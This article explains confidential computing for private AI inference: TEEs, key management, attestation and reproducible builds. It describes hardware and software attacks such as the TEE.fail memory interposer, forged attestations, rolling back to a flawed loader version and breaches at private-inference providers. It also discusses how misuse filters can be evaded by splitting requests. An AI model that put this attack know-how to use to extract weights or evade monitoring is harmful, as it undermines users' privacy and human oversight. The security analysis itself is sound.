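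The program inside the TEE is a general-purpose loader. It contains no secrets, and it receives the weights and records in encrypted form after it starts. The lab can therefore publish the program without revealing its model, and use it to run many different models.

An AI accelerator, such as a GPU, also has to be inside the protected area. Some accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own isolation, encryption and attestation. The H100 needs a CVM on the main processor, but in principle an accelerator could receive data that stays encrypted all the way from the user. The main processor would then handle only ciphertext and would need no TEE.

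Accelerators without these features can be attached to a TEE on the main processor. The hardware or hypervisor must then ensure that only this TEE can reach the accelerator, or the designers can treat the entire virtual machine as the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not fully secure, because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. Using a whole virtual machine also puts its operating system inside the TEE, which gives attackers more code to search for flaws.

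### Who holds the key to the weights

The lab encrypts its weights before uploading them, so the TEE needs a key to decrypt them. A key management service checks the TEE's attestation, as the phone did in the earlier example, and then sends the key, encrypted so that only that TEE can read it.

The remaining problem is where to run the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places:

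| Location | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's account with the cloud company | Easy to set up, often with built-in support for checking TEEs | The cloud company, or someone who takes over the account, could change the rules and release the key |
| A machine the lab owns | A hijacked cloud account can't change the rules | The lab must secure the machine and its network connection, and check attestations correctly |
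| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build, especially where the TEE has no permanent storage |

The cloud account is the most convenient choice, but it fits poorly with the assumption that the parties distrust one another. An attacker who stole an administrator's login could find the encrypted weights in storage, give themselves permission to use the key and decrypt everything without touching the TEE. A machine owned by the lab avoids this, provided the lab can run a secure key service. Keeping the key inside the TEE gives the strongest protection, but without permanent storage the TEE may have to stay on to keep the key in memory.

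Wherever the service runs, its list of approved software needs maintenance. Suppose the lab finds a serious flaw in version 12 of its loader and moves to version 13, but forgets to remove version 12 from the list. An attacker who controls the host can restart version 12. Its attestation is genuine, so the service releases the key, and the attacker uses the flaw to extract the weights. The report also recommends logging every use of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the service offline until someone needs to load the weights.

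### Why everyone has to check the code

Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to audit the source code of the attested program. The lab and the cloud company could share the code only with each other, but then the hospital would have to trust their reading. If the code is open source, the hospital or an expert it hires can check it for a line that saves patient records.

The hospital must also know that the running program came from that source code. If the lab builds the program alone, it could publish harmless code and add a few lines before compiling it. A reproducible build guards against this by producing an identical file each time, so the hospital can build the program itself and calculate its fingerprint. If the hospital gets 7f3a and the attestation also contains 7f3a, the lab has added nothing to the published code.

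Every stage has to be reproducible, including the final packaging of the software for the TEE. Where that isn't possible, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, or the parties can adopt a program that an independent group has built and checked. Matching fingerprints don't prove that the source code is safe, and they may not reveal a compromised compiler if every party uses the same one.

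Neither Meta's nor Google's consumer service met this standard when its auditors examined it. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, describes a business service from the Canadian AI company Cohere that may come closer. Cohere plans to open-source all the software that serves its models, so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data.

### Protecting weights from governments

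For the lab, the worst case may be a foreign intelligence service stealing a dangerous model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security. Levels 4 and 5 are meant to withstand attackers from state-sponsored groups up to the most capable nation-states, and RAND recommends them for models whose theft could cause serious harm.

At both levels, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for weights where available. The TEE must resist physical attacks and run only audited, signed code, and the key to the weights must be created and stored inside it. Of the three locations, only the TEE meets the last requirement. The physical requirement is also hard to meet, since Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its threat model.

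Encrypting a model during inference does not protect its other copies. An unencrypted backup from training would let a thief bypass the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the most dangerous models may need protection from the start of training, even against their owners. Encrypted copies need guarding too, because a thief could keep them until someone breaks the encryption or steals the key.

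### From principles to products

Pattern Labs and Anthropic published design principles rather than a usable service. Their diagrams show a reference design, and they describe their list of threats as less than a full security review. A faithful implementation would let the parties avoid trusting one another with their data, but they would all still have to trust the hardware and depend on its signing keys remaining secret.

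The same mutual distrust can arise in testing AI models. Google DeepMind (2026) has since announced a pilot with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and other organisations to run a Gemini model against confidential test questions. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* that the set-up was designed to protect the questions from Google and the model's weights from Google's partners.

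Anthropic's own announcements have so far addressed related problems. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system that stores data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, with a phased release from autumn 2026. Anthropic wants to offer businesses the privacy of zero data retention while still detecting misuse, such as attacks that use a customer's stolen login. Customer-controlled storage limits who keeps the data afterwards, but it does not by itself stop the server operator from reading a prompt while the model processes it.

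Anthropic moved more directly into confidential computing in October 2026 by buying Opaque Systems, whose platform runs AI on sensitive data inside TEEs (Kovacs, 2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) had earlier described how the platform uses attestation to show that Opaque itself can't access customers' data. Opaque's team was joining Anthropic while Opaque prepared to close (三村, 2026). According to LeMagIT (2026), Anthropic intends to use the technology to secure AI agents as they carry out tasks for users.

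## Where the designs remain open to attack or doubt

Meta and Google run private AI in data centres they control. Both designs are meant to keep insiders out, but some insiders can open the servers, and AMD and Intel do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks.

### Physical access to the servers

In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix describe a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but theirs cost under $1,000. It worked on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, points out that the attacker must compromise the operating system as well as gain physical access to the server. A rogue administrator with a key to the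 server room might manage both.

The attack exploits a compromise that Intel made to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. The processor encrypts the same value at the same address identically every time, so an observer can see when a value recurs and sometimes work out what it is. AMD's server chips share the weakness. Intel has indicated that it can't fix this on existing chips with an update.

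Two attacks disclosed shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, also required physical access. They worked only on the older DDR4 memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. Intel (2025) says WireTap inferred readable data from encrypted memory on Intel servers. Battering RAM exposed protected memory on Intel and AMD chips.

TEE.fail reported a more serious break of attestation on Intel's processors than on AMD's. On Intel's, Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a machine that still had fully trusted status, which let them sign false attestations for any computer, including one with no protection. On AMD's latest generation, they extracted a signing key belonging to a program inside a CVM, but they did not report extracting the key that signs AMD's attestations. Meta and Google both use AMD, so against their designs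 this attack would let someone steal secrets from a particular server but would not by itself let them pass off a fake server as a genuine one.

Meta has also made a stolen private key less useful. In the version NCC Group examined, a CVM created one key pair at start-up and might keep it for a long time. According to the 2026 white paper, a CVM creates a new pair for every connection request, so an attacker would have to extract a new key each time to keep impersonating the server.

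Chuang and colleagues got past Nvidia's checks without breaking an Nvidia chip. They took a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own. The attestation showed that a real GPU was running in confidential mode somewhere, but did not tie it to a particular CVM. Normally the software inside the CVM provides that link by checking the GPU attached to it, and the main processor attests to the software. Because the team could forge Intel's attestation, the link was no longer reliable. They ran a chatbot interface that passed Nvidia's attestation despite having no TEE protection.

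Meta's phones depend on the same chain, with AMD in place of Intel. The CVM checks its GPU at start-up and shuts down if the check fails. The check is recent. Hess and colleagues found in 2025 that the machines running the models did not yet verify Nvidia's attestation.

AMD and Intel still treat physical attacks as out of scope, and AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it therefore planned no mitigations. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. The exclusion makes sense if a data centre's owner protects the machines and the customer mainly fears hackers or other tenants. It makes much less sense for WhatsApp users, because the owner's staff are among the people they want protection from. Schneier also objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that enclaves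 are supposed to address.

TEE.fail defeated attestation on Intel's chips without Intel's help. Meta's white paper is therefore wrong about those chips when it argues that defeating attestation "would require collusion with our hardware vendors". For AMD's chips, leaked signing keys were already available online when Trail of Bits did its audit. The white paper lists physical attacks among the threats, and one of its defences is to encrypt all of a CVM's memory, but TEE.fail extracted secrets from memory encrypted in the same way.

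Before TEE.fail appeared, Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group considered hardware attacks improbable, provided that phones accepted only devices Meta owned. They based this partly on the need for custom tools and specialist knowledge. Repeating TEE.fail still takes expertise, but the equipment is no longer much of an obstacle.

Meta's best defence against an attacker who extracts a key from a second-hand AMD chip is its public list of authorised processors, which should not include that chip. The white paper says phones check every log entry their policy requires, but it doesn't specify whether that includes the processor's entry. Some other TEE services have adopted similar lists or now check that a machine is in a known data centre.

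Such checks matter because attestation does not show where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection. In every case, a client could verify a legitimate server and still send its data to a compromised one. SC Media names Private Processing among the affected systems. An outsider would find this attack difficult against WhatsApp, because the phone also encrypts its request for Meta's gateway, so a working connection must have involved Meta's infrastructure. An insider who controls the routing behind the gateway would not face that obstacle.

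The list also can't protect an authorised processor from tampering by the people who maintain it. Hess and colleagues recommended tamper-evident servers, records of who has handled each processor, and eventually outside verification of physical security. The white paper promises only industry-standard physical controls. An independent inspection confirming that the listed processors are in sealed machines in Meta's buildings would do much to settle the dispute.

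Google's frontend also runs on AMD processors. Google's design assumes that users trust the company as a whole, so physical attacks mainly threaten its promise about individual employees. That promise depends on who can enter its data centres and whether anyone would notice them opening a server.

### Whether outsiders can tell what the code does

Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argue that *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*. End-to-end encryption helps guarantee mathematically that a messaging company can't read a conversation, but it can't guarantee what happens after a message arrives on a phone, and AI features blur that boundary. They are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the device. They question whether TEEs solve the problem once the work moves to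 a company's server.

EFF also wants messaging companies to give users an accessible way to turn off AI access to encrypted chats. WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting stops everyone in a chat from using its messages for AI features. When it is off, one person can send a whole group's messages for summarising, whatever the others prefer.

In 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published a more detailed criticism of Meta's design, *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*. The ACLU objects that Meta offered researchers only some of the source code, along with compiled programs, which are harder to analyse. Checking some components can't establish how the whole system behaves, and a language model is difficult to audit even with full access. Audits are also expensive, and the ACLU asks who will pay for them.

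Meta has paid for two substantial audits, publishes fingerprints through Cloudflare and rewards researchers who report flaws. But an audit covers the software as it was at the time, and Meta releases a new base image for its CVMs about once a week. Bakos Lang and colleagues suggested regular reviews of the private models and prompts, and proposed that Meta deposit copies with a third party so that investigators could later determine exactly what had been running.

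Smaller companies that sell private inference are already more open, but their record is mixed. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two breaches from that autumn. In one, the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala, which runs only TEE-based inference. Phala's breached server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. An open-source developer had previously reported similar problems at Phala.

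The other breach was at NEAR AI, where an attacker ran malicious code inside the TEE in early November. The hardware worked as intended, but the software running on it was vulnerable. An open-source model-serving program had a control route that could run code, and NEAR had never set a password for it. A second flaw, in NEAR's own software, let outside requests reach that route.

Outside reviewers had come close to preventing this attack. The company teemoon had reviewed every NEAR AI image since July, and in August it reported that the control routes had no password, but it missed the route that could run code and the flaw that let the attacker in. Separately, four volunteer reviews missed a weakness in the encryption used by Venice, another provider. The key for encrypting each answer travelled outside the protected part of the message, so someone who controlled Venice's servers could substitute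 their own key and read the answers. Another researcher, writing as KTibow, eventually reported the weakness.

These cases support the ACLU's doubts about auditing, but they also show the value of open code. Volunteers found problems in NEAR's and Venice's systems because they could inspect the code. But their reviews were irregular, and Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these companies share. Meta has had more professional scrutiny, but outsiders see less of its code.

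Meta could test its claim that cheating would be "publicly discoverable" by hiding harmless flaws in the programs it releases, then measuring how many outside researchers find and how long it takes. If a planted flaw went unnoticed for six months, users would have a better idea of how much protection to expect.

### What a court order could reach

A government might demand someone's past or future conversations. Suppose a court orders Meta on Friday to produce a WhatsApp summary from Monday. Meta should have no copy of the conversation to hand over, because Private Processing keeps no messages after a request ends and the session's temporary keys are also gone. The messages may still be on the phones of the people in the chat.

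Web searches reach Meta's ordinary servers in readable form, though without the user's identity. Someone could record the encrypted traffic and keep it until a quantum computer can break the encryption, a risk that Hess and colleagues reported. Google's planned memory feature would keep encrypted personal data on Google's servers and the keys on users' devices.

Commentators have welcomed this protection against demands for old data. The legal scholar Christakis concludes, in an analysis summarised by the Cross-Border Data Forum, that Meta has "renounced, by hardware design" its ability to read Incognito Chat. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* warns that intimate fragments of millions of people's conversations could be exposed, citing the New York Times litigation involving OpenAI. It supports legal privilege for conversations with AI, but argues that the case for privilege needs a technical safeguard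 as well as a company's promise.

Meta can fairly be said to have renounced access to past conversations, but not to future ones, because it still writes the software. If a court wanted next month's requests, it could make Meta change the software on its servers. Phones would refuse the altered version unless Cloudflare had logged its fingerprint. The log entry would be public, but it would look much like the routine weekly updates around it. Anonymous routing would also make it hard to collect one person's requests without collecting many other people's.

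Changing the WhatsApp app might be an easier attack. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that users rely on the app stores to deliver a genuine copy and on Meta not to put anything malicious in it. Some of the danger that critics attribute to private AI already exists in WhatsApp, because the app handles readable messages and a compromised version could leak them even without Private Processing.

Private Processing adds new companies for a government to approach. The ACLU warns that AMD or Nvidia could be coerced or tricked into giving up signing keys. WhatsApp trusts AMD's root key, which is at the top of the chain of signatures on every AMD attestation. Someone with AMD's signing keys could certify a computer with no protection, and the phone would accept its signature as genuine.

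The theft of a single processor's key would do less damage, but AMD has no good way to revoke it. Its certificates for individual chips last seven years, and its revocation lists cover only the intermediate keys above them. Meta therefore has to rely on its own list of processors to reject one whose key has been stolen.

To intercept WhatsApp requests, an attacker with a false AMD certificate would also need a way through Meta's gateway and, if phones enforce the list, an entry for the false processor in Cloudflare's log. These requirements make secret cooperation by one company less useful. They offer less protection against the United States government, since Meta, AMD, Nvidia, Cloudflare and Fastly are all American.

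Technical audits can't show how these companies would respond to a secret order. A court ruling on whether a government may force a provider to alter attested software would answer part of the question. It would also help if the companies routinely published every program and processor certificate, because they could not then comply with such an order without leaving evidence that outsiders might find.

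### Misuse that nobody can review

If Meta can't read a conversation, its staff can't check whether someone is using the AI to plan a crime. This mattered little when Private Processing only summarised messages, but it matters more now that Incognito Chat lets people hold private conversations with Meta AI. However, the service launched without image upload or generation, according to *The Day the Provider*. Miller reports that OpenAI is testing private inference, so the issue may soon reach other chatbots.

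Meta runs automated checks inside the TEE. In the summary service that NCC Group examined, a model called Output Guard, running in its own CVM with its own GPU, checked each summary against Meta's standards. The 2026 white paper also lists a database and thresholds for "integrity checks" among the files the orchestrator loads. Outsiders can't read the full rules because Meta keeps its models and system prompts private.

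According to the white paper, Meta must not be able to observe anything that would reveal a classifier's verdict, including the amount of data sent to it. Text logs can leave the CVM only if they match approved patterns built into the measured software. Numerical counters leave without further filtering because, Meta says, they contain no user data. If these restrictions work, Meta does not learn that a particular request triggered a filter.

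If a blocked request always produced the same short refusal, the length of the answer might still reveal that the request was blocked, as in the keyword attack that Trail of Bits described. The version that NCC Group examined did not pad messages to hide their length.

Meta also can't respond to misuse in the usual way, by tracing a harmful request to an account and banning its owner. It can still limit how many anonymous tokens an account receives. A person could also split a harmful project across several innocent-looking conversations, and no filter would check them together.

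Google also passes Gemini's answers through filters before they reach the phone. Because the phone relies on Google to check the server software, users have to trust Google's internal controls over what the filters record or report.

People who favour private AI argue that monitoring also has drawbacks. *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat* gives the example of someone who never asks about a worrying symptom because they don't feel safe doing so. Anthropic's planned safeguards for businesses reflect the opposite concern that a provider should still be able to detect misuse.

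Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers using TEEs to monitor and restrict AI while preserving users' privacy. For example, a TEE could report that a model had followed an agreed rule without revealing the conversation. She says it is unclear whether the security assumptions are acceptable. A government relying on such reports would face the same problem as a WhatsApp user, because the company being monitored might own the building that houses the hardware.

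Filters also give privacy advocates reason to worry. After an update, a rule that blocks instructions for making a weapon could flag a political topic and send a report to the provider. Publishing the rules would let outsiders check for this, but would also help people evade them. Meta could instead show the rules to independent reviewers and publish the code that controls what leaves the TEE.

Researchers can test the filters without seeing anyone's private messages, by sending their own harmful requests and counting how many get through. Such tests would not reveal how often real users misuse the service, and a provider that keeps its privacy promise would not know either.
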